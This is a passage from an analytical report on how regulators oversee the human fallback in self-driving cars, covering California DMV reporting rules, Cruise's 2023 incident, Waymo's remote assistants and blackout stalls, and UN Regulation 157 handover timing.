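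- **Immobilisations.** The company reports each time a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. It states how long the car was stuck, what staff tried, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.
- **Miles travelled.** During testing, the company reports these for each vehicle, separately for driving with and without a test driver.
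- **Hard braking.** This covers braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. It applies only to testing.

Most of these reports are monthly, and companies didn't have to start filing them until 120 days after the regulation took effect, so there is little data yet. The hard-braking figures should be the easiest to compare, because sensors can detect hard braking as defined without human judgment. But they will miss a lot of city driving, where speed limits are often below 35 mph.

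The regulation requires companies to report a system failure regardless of what a later simulation predicts would have happened, which closes one loophole. But the company still decides what counts as a malfunction. If Vasquez had looked up and braked in time in Tempe, Uber could have argued that its software had performed as designed and that there was no failure to report.

The new reports are less useful for checking the human fallback because they leave out precautionary takeovers. Such a takeover may tell engineers little about the car, but it does show that the driver was awake and paying attention. The new reports also count only the failures that a driver caught. A failure that the driver missed will show up only if it led to a crash or hard braking, so neither the old system nor the new one can show what share of the car's mistakes its driver caught.

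### What Cruise showed its regulators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services separately from the Department of Motor Vehicles, allowed it to carry paying customers around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit. It thought either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

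On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the department's officials the next day and showed them a video that, according to the department, ended when the car first stopped. The department wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

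Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to play all of it for regulators, but that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Even by this account, officials were relying on Cruise to learn what its car had done to a pedestrian.

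The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. It paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted to submitting a false report. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It never regained permission to run without a driver in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

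The suspension also drew attention to Cruise's remote staff. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that these workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in an online forum that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. He added that many sessions were quick confirmations or ended before the human did anything.

Both figures could be true, although they sound very different. A car that averages 12 mph takes 25 minutes to cover five miles, and 2% to 4% of that is 30 to 60 seconds. One figure makes the car look dependent on people and the other nearly independent, so it matters a great deal which one a company publishes. Neither shows how often the advice was right, or what the car would have done without it.

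Outsiders could not check either number. A car stays in autonomous mode while a remote assistant advises it, so these sessions did not count as disengagements. The 2026 reports do not count them either, unless the car ends up immobilised. The department can ask a company how often its remote assistants help, but it still does not collect the figure routinely.

The new regulation addresses some of what went wrong in 2023. Companies must now send the department the full crash report that they send to NHTSA, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. The department can also demand video and a complete description of an incident. But the compulsory recorder only has to cover the moments before a collision, and in the Cruise case the dragging came afterwards. Officials can ask for later footage if it exists, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

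Because companies own the cars, cameras and logs, regulators must rely on permit holders for most of their information, but they can get some of it elsewhere. In the Cruise case, another agency supplied the correction. According to the Assembly's paper, the department likewise knew about stranded cars only through social media and news reports. A permit condition is safer when someone outside the company, such as a police officer or dispatcher, has a direct way to report that the fallback failed.

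### Restrictions short of a suspension

The department can now restrict a company's driverless operations without suspending its permit or relying on a voluntary promise. It can reduce the size of the company's fleet, keep its cars off certain roads, limit their hours, bar them from driving in bad weather, or order a test driver or other staff back into the car. A restriction can take effect at once if the department finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating.

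Putting a driver back in the car makes sense when the remote fallback is too slow. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. A remote operator could have done little in that time. The department took away the permit, and when it let the company return in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This gives the department reports from outside the company, but the design is a little weak. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to someone from the company, and does not have to send the department a copy. The California State Assembly also points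 out that the notice carries no set penalty.

In November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, a major use of its power to restrict. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. A motorist's video of the second incident spread online. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there was no collision.

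*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) had already reported a recall in June over the same behaviour. The department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

The restriction took effect on 11 November and applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can apparently still test on freeways with a safety driver, which would return it to the first stage for those roads while its taxis keep running on city streets. Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway driving nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

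This response was quicker and more proportionate than any available against Cruise in August 2023. The department gave reasons that concern how the cars drove, but did not say whether remote staff knew that three of them had entered a closed road. Waymo must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem to get the restriction lifted. The department could use that requirement to ask when Waymo's remote staff first noticed each car and what they did next.

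## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Waymo's remote assistants wait in a pool and answer requests from its cars, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey on 17 February 2026. They do not watch the cars drive. If a car enters a closed stretch of freeway without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and the assistants may never know.

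Declining vigilance is less of a worry with a remote assistant than with a safety driver, who has to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. The assistant gets a series of short tasks and knows each time that something needs attention. But the arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help, and on an assistant being free to respond.

### How a request works

At Waymo, a request goes roughly like this:

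1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane or a set of traffic lights with no power. It may ask for help even when it could confidently go ahead by itself.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. Some requests need only a yes or no, while others need a suggested path around an obstacle.
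4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

McNamara puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". The car stays in control during that time and usually resolves the situation before anyone replies. In one example he gives, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

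Other companies divide the work slightly differently. A Motional car typically stops, then sends the assistant a proposed plan to approve or change. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The company describes this as guidance, and its software can still reject the manoeuvre. But if a car needs a person's approval before it does something, that person helps decide whether it happens, even though software does the steering.

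Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 staff had used it only in training.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The American half includes the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, police and towing.

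Waymo requires its remote assistants to have a clean driving record for at least the past five years and to take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months, 45% of them undergo a random drug and alcohol test. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained.

In 2025 Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the programme. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice document on remote assistance. The audit is better evidence than a declaration alone, but it mostly covers training and procedure. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and on how long they take, so it should have a good idea of how often they are wrong, but McNamara's letter doesn't include an error rate.

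### Markey's inquiry

McNamara was replying to an inquiry that Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opened on 3 February 2026. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked, among other things, how often cars call for help, how often the assistant's answer changes what the car does, where the assistants work, and how long the connection takes. After follow-up questions, his office published its findings on 31 March.

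None of the seven would say how often humans intervene. McNamara called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well the system performs. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility argued that the rates keep changing and that companies' figures aren't comparable. Gerardo Interiano of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional came closest to answering, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It didn't give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its assistants have become less busy.

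DuPuis's concern about comparability is reasonable, since the same kind of work could seem constant or negligible depending on which of Cruise's two 2023 figures one read. A regulator could solve that by writing a common definition. The secrecy argument is weaker. McNamara objected to putting the figures in a letter that might be published without legal protection, but that is little reason to withhold them from a regulator that can receive them in confidence.

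The companies disclosed more about their assistants' driving licences. Waymo is the only one with a substantial share of assistants who have no US licence. Its assistants in the Philippines must hold a Philippine licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Motional makes an exception for a few people who cannot get a licence because of a disability.

The figures for delay varied more:

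| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where the assistants work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
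| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States |

Markey's office treats Waymo's slower overseas connection as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters very little when a car is waiting for advice, because a person needs seconds to look at the scene and reply.

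Markey had also asked for more useful figures, the average and longest times between a car's request and the moment a human starts work on it. McNamara defined delay as transmission time and answered mainly on that basis. He gave an average of a few seconds for the whole exchange but no longest time, though Waymo had experienced a very bad case two months earlier.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told Markey's office that their software keeps control of the vehicle and would ignore dangerous advice. Most added that a car can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Interiano wrote that if nobody answered an Aurora truck, it would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If all this is right, wrong or slow answers from remote assistants do no harm, though slow ones waste time.

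An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 appears to conflict with the part about dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus displaying these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

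Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had caused the error. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain the error. Delay is also unlikely to have caused it, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it requested help, and the bus's arms were still extended when the car drove off. The simplest explanation is that the assistant looked at the scene and misjudged it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

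The companies can fairly say that the software made the final decision, but it had little basis for rejecting the remote assistant's answer. It had requested help because it could not reliably determine whether the signals were active. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but rejecting a wrong answer about a flashing light is much harder because the car would already need to have interpreted the light correctly. Leaving the final decision to the software therefore probably protects better against physical obstacles than against mistakes about the law or the meaning of a scene.

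The human also made this outcome worse, because the car was stopped, as the law required, until the assistant replied. A record of the incident would show a trained assistant, a working connection and an answered request, which would satisfy most checks that the fallback was present and qualified.

Inserting recorded events into an assistant's normal shift would come closer to measuring what failed here. Waymo already trains assistants on playbacks of real events, so it could insert recordings of school buses and count the wrong answers. A regulator could ask for the result or choose the recordings.

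Austin's school district had been reporting Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before the January incident. The NTSB later began looking into another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Investigators have described an assistant's wrong answer only in the January case, so it would be a mistake to blame remote assistance for all of these cases.

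### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

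In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January, Waymo (2026) described what happened. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars operated without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and assistants took longer to respond. Because the cars were designed to wait for a response, some sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

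Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the Commission's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic and so overstates how many were due to the queue. The filing does not give the number of requests, the length of the queue or the longest wait.

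The city's experience was worse than those percentages suggest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported after a hearing in March that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, including the one that was on hold for 53 minutes. They had so much trouble getting through that the mayor contacted the company's executives himself, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

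The power cut tests the companies' other assurance, that a car can reach a safe state alone. The waiting cars had stopped and were unlikely to hit anyone, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction can endanger a patient by blocking an ambulance. McNamara wrote that the software resolves most requests before an assistant answers. This may well be true across all requests, but Waymo had designed the car to wait at dark traffic lights.

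Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems mostly right. Waymo knew its cars would send requests to staff about dark traffic signals, and large power cuts are foreseeable in California. The disruption happened because the software was cautious and Waymo had too few staff to answer its requests.

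Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that the cars request help less often. At the March hearing, the company would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but also more dark junctions that cars cross without a human check. Waymo has not disclosed how often those checks caught mistakes, so it is unclear how much losing them matters.

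Regulators had to press Waymo for basic numbers. On 9 January, its representative declined to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, after a judge ruled on the unanswered questions, the company supplied the number of stops and said it was doing so voluntarily.

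### How many assistants are enough

Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so this example uses assumed rates. Suppose all 3,000 cars are driving, each sends one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars then generate 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 50 assistants busy on average. With 70 on duty, about 20 are usually free. A car would rarely have to wait, as long as requests arrive independently of each other.

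During a power cut, requests for remote help do not arrive independently, because every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at the same time. If the rate triples to three requests per car per hour, 150 requests arrive each minute, enough to keep 150 assistants busy. The 70 assistants on duty can answer only 70 a minute, so the queue at first grows by 80 cars every minute.

If every car waits for its answer, the queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At that point, about 1,400 cars are driving and 1,600 are stopped, and each request takes about 23 minutes even though every assistant is busy the whole time.

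Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumed requests per car per hour | Assumed minutes per request | Assistants busy on average | With 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | Almost everyone is idle |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | Cars rarely wait |
| 1 | 3 | 150 | The queue grows |
| 3 | 1 | 150 | The queue grows |

A regulator who knows only the number of assistants and the number of cars can work out how much help is available, but not how much the cars need. The 70 assistants can provide 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour, which could be fourteen times what the fleet needs or less than half. Cruise estimated in 2023 that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, or 1.2 to 2.4 minutes an hour, so 70 assistants might or might not be enough at that rate. Waymo's cars today may need far less.

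Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day, so many of the 3,000 cars must be parked or charging at any given moment. On an ordinary day, the company's position is therefore more comfortable than the example implies. That may not hold on a bad day, when the peak matters more than the average.

Waymo can do this calculation properly. McNamara wrote that the company tracks requests by city and time of day "to ensure adequate staffing". The request rate is essential for staffing, though he may be right that the raw count is a poor measure of how well a car drives, since cars often request help and then solve the problem without it. A regulator would need the number of requests that reach a human, the time each one takes and the number of cars driving, for a normal hour and for the worst hour of the year. It would also need to know which kinds of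 request leave a car stationary until someone answers.

A company can also limit the queue by taking cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and will activate more of them or reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. Waymo suspended its service in December, but only after almost an hour of unusually heavy demand. A permit could require a company to start withdrawing cars once the wait for an assistant passes a set limit, and an official could check compliance from the logs.

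### Proposals in Congress

When Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings, he asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and his office promised a bill covering where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Donnelly's blog post *Remote assistance operators* describes proposed legislation that would limit how many vehicles one person can oversee and require assistants to be in the United States with a local licence.

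Several other federal bills touch on the subject:

- The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in the Senate in January 2026, before his inquiry, would make companies report miles travelled and unplanned stoppages, according to his office's announcement.
- The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants for driverless commercial vehicles to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). It is mainly aimed at trucks.
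- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July, would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported.
- The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could displace California's new rules on remote staff.

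None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. The federal government was also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Requiring assistants to work in the United States would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the assistant who gave it was in Michigan. Reports of stoppages would have been more useful after the San Francisco power cut, because the Commission could have had the figures without a dispute over trade secrets. But those reports would count only cars that had already got stuck, so the Commission could not use them to learn in advance that a company was running short of assistants.

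A local bill in Washington, D.C. deals with staffing more directly. According to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), the 9 November version would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. An official could check a ratio by counting operators and vehicles. To choose a sensible ratio, the department would first need to find out how often vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

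## Cars that must hand control back to the driver

In a privately owned Level 3 car, the person who must respond to a transition demand is in the driver's seat and may be watching a film, whereas a remote assistant sits at a screen and expects requests. Under UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, ordinary driver assistance never replaces the driver, and only an automated system may let the driver disengage from driving.

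The main regulation for such cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020), with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four supplements adopted by mid-2025, when 59 parties applied the regulation. The supplements deal with matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and do not change the handover times.

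### From the last blink to a stop

The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles, the car issues a transition demand.

The car must detect at least two separate signs from the past 30 seconds that the driver is available to take over. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Manufacturers choose the combination and have to justify it with evidence.

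| Stage | What the car must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The driver stops showing signs of availability | Detect it | Within 30 seconds |
| Warning | Give a distinctive warning until the driver responds | At most 15 seconds before a transition demand |
| Transition demand | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switch off entertainment on the car's own screens | Starts when the car detects the need |
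| Escalation | Strengthen the signal and add vibration | Within 4 seconds of the demand |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Slow to a stop with hazard lights on | No earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except in a severe failure |

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h. If the manufacturer uses all the time allowed for detection and warning, and the car begins to stop at the earliest permitted moment, it travels for 55 seconds and about two kilometres before it starts to slow. Braking takes at least another nine seconds, because the car should normally aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The regulation sets no latest time for starting the stop, so the whole sequence could last longer.

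The availability check only has to establish that someone could respond. A person absorbed in a film blinks and moves their head, so they should pass. This would be alarming in a car that needed constant supervision, like Uber's test car in Tempe, but in these cars the automated system has to keep driving safely throughout.

The car also issues a transition demand before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, and must do so early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues the demand when it detects the problem. Switching off the car's own screens removes one distraction, but the driver may still be using a phone or reading a newspaper.

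The driver can end automated driving in several ways. During a demand to take over, the driver can do so by holding the steering wheel while the car confirms that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head towards the driving task. They can also steer firmly enough to override the system, brake or accelerate while holding the wheel, or use the off switch. In none of these cases does the car have to confirm that the person is driving steadily. After the handover, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, though it may provide some corrective steering that it gradually phases out. Emergency braking stays available, unlike in Uber's test cars.

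### What the recorder stores

Every car with such a system has a device that records exchanges of control. It logs when the system starts and stops, and how the driver turned it off. For each transition demand, it logs the reason, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, collisions and minimum risk manoeuvres. Each entry includes the date, the time accurate to one second and a way to identify the software version.

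An investigator can compare two of the recorder's entries to estimate how long a driver took to respond. But the recorder does not have to keep video, the direction of the driver's gaze, the steering after the handover, or the warning that comes before a demand to take over. The required record might therefore not show that a driver dozed off and woke to that warning ten times on one trip.

National and regional law governs who may read the data, but the regulation requires that the data survive a serious crash, resist tampering and be readable through the standard diagnostic port that garages use. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation mentions 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, as a capacity under consideration.

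### How a model gets approved

A manufacturer seeks approval from one country's type-approval authority, and other countries that apply the regulation generally accept that approval. The authority works with a technical service, an organisation that carries out or witnesses the tests.

Regulators start with documents in which the manufacturer describes the system, lists the situations that trigger a transition demand, and explains how the car detects whether the driver is available and attentive. The manufacturer also analyses what could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse. The authority spot-checks selected hazards and audits the company's safety management. The manufacturer keeps some confidential analysis, but inspectors can ask to see it.

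On a test track, the technical service checks how the car handles a blocked lane, a vehicle cutting in and a crossing pedestrian. The authority chooses the exact speeds and distances, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test. To verify the handover rules, the authority also checks whether the car detects an unbuckled seat belt, issues and escalates a demand that the driver take over, and stops if nobody responds. It must also simulate a fault in at least one component.

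Tests on public roads follow. They normally include at least five hours in heavy congestion and, for models that can handle it, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. The testers have to override the system with the steering wheel, the brake and the accelerator.

All this can show a great deal about the car, but much less about the people who will buy it. The regulation mentions "testing with real end users" only as one example of how a manufacturer might validate its design. A model could apparently win approval without anyone measuring how a sample of ordinary drivers copes with an unexpected demand to take over, and a professional tester who knows the demand is coming is a poor substitute for them.

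After approval, the authority can inspect the manufacturer's quality controls at any time and normally does so every two years. Inspectors check whether the factory still builds the car as approved. The manufacturer also has to monitor incidents on the road and report critical ones, such as collisions with other road users. It does not have to report ordinary takeover times, although its cars record the data needed to calculate them.

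Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, so a car may have trouble on roads far from the authority that approved it. Countries have been trying to address this problem. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would have the approving authority upload a manufacturer's incident reports to a shared database within 14 days. Another would require the authority, at least 30 days before approving a system, to consult the other countries where the system can operate. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the second proposal in September, and a final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

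### How long drivers need

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control of an automated car when they were under no time pressure. In a simulator, 26 people monitored the car on one drive and read a newspaper on another. When the car asked them to resume control, the median response took about 4.6 seconds after monitoring and 6.1 seconds after reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds.

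Those times end when the person takes control, but driving well again can take longer. *Transition to manual* (2014), another simulator study, by Natasha Merat and colleagues, examined how people drove after the automation switched off. It did so either at a regular interval or after the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers in both conditions needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. Their steering was steadier when they could predict the switch-off, which is another reason to be careful with results from testers who expect one.

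On this evidence, ten seconds is long enough for a typical driver to take the wheel, but too short for the slowest drivers, and much too short for a driver to return to steady driving. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in the time Merat's drivers needed to steady their driving.

Neither result directly predicts crashes. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry, and the regulation's stronger warnings after four seconds might have made the slowest respond sooner. A car can also wander a little within its lane without hitting anything. Still, the two studies point to different problems. A longer interval would help drivers who are slow to respond, but not a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds, glances at the road and ends the automated driving, because the unsteady period starts after that.

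### If the driver does nothing

The argument for ten seconds is that the system, not the driver, is supposed to prevent a crash. During a takeover request, the system has to keep driving, brake for hazards and stop if nobody takes over. Ten seconds is therefore the minimum wait before the car begins that stop, and a manufacturer can allow more. The regulation separately requires enough time for a safe transition.

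The sensor requirements make this defence fairly convincing for obstacles on the road. At 130 km/h the car must be able to detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds. In ten seconds it would travel 361 metres. A driver reading a newspaper could not be expected to react in time to a stationary lorry detected at 150 metres, so the car must be able to stop behind it without help.

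The defence is weaker in three situations. One is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. The car may then begin its stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system might no longer meet all its requirements. A driver who can take over quickly matters most in this situation, where the driver also has the least time to do so.

The stop itself can also be a problem. A system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder, but it may do so only if conditions allow. A system limited to lower speeds may stop in its lane, which is reasonable in a traffic jam but less safe once traffic is moving again.

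The hardest case is a driver who takes over quickly but poorly, which the rules cover much less thoroughly than a driver who doesn't respond. If the driver ignores the demand to take over, the car stays in control and stops. But if the driver responds before understanding what is happening, the car hands over control and most of its protection ends. In this narrow sense, a driver who half wakes up and takes over can be worse off than one who stays asleep.

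### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice for one of them, UN Regulation 185, on 30 July. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of that notice, so it cannot be in force before late January 2027.

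The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A related supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already had approval under the new regulation, so manufacturers could choose between the two routes. A safety case can cover a particular car's handover in more depth than a ten-second rule, but is harder for an outsider to check.

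Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, were already proposing changes to the handover rules in October. The summaries published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that several of them address the unready driver:

- The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and could take full control back if the driving became unsafe.
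- The driver would have to show an appropriate response to the handover before counting as "suitably engaged".
- If the driver was still not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and move to a safe state.

The first proposal would do more about the problem Merat and colleagues measured than a longer countdown would. Other proposals would require escalating warnings and the suspension of entertainment on the car's screens, as Regulation 157 already does. A separate British paper for the same meeting found that some requirements in the new regulation have no specific provision for assessing them. None of these changes had reached a final vote by the end of that meeting.

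### Few cars left to regulate

The best-known cars that used the handover were leaving the market while regulators were refining it. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h.

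Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot had been the only system in a private car in the United States that let drivers take their eyes off the road. BMW planned to drop its own system with the 7 Series facelift in late April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis had shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

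The reasons were mostly commercial. The technology was expensive and useful in few places, and S&P Global (2026) adds that customers were disappointed by how regularly it deactivated. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, about the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows. For now, both companies are concentrating on assistance systems that the driver must supervise constantly. These systems avoid the sudden handover, but drivers then have the same problem as safety drivers, who must keep watching a machine that rarely fails.

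On 15 December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for use in limited areas, according to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch* (2025). Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic, and China Daily reported that it may do so only on specified roads in Chongqing. The Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Neither may change lanes by itself, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. The first Level 3 licence plates went to only three cars, all Arcfox, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*.

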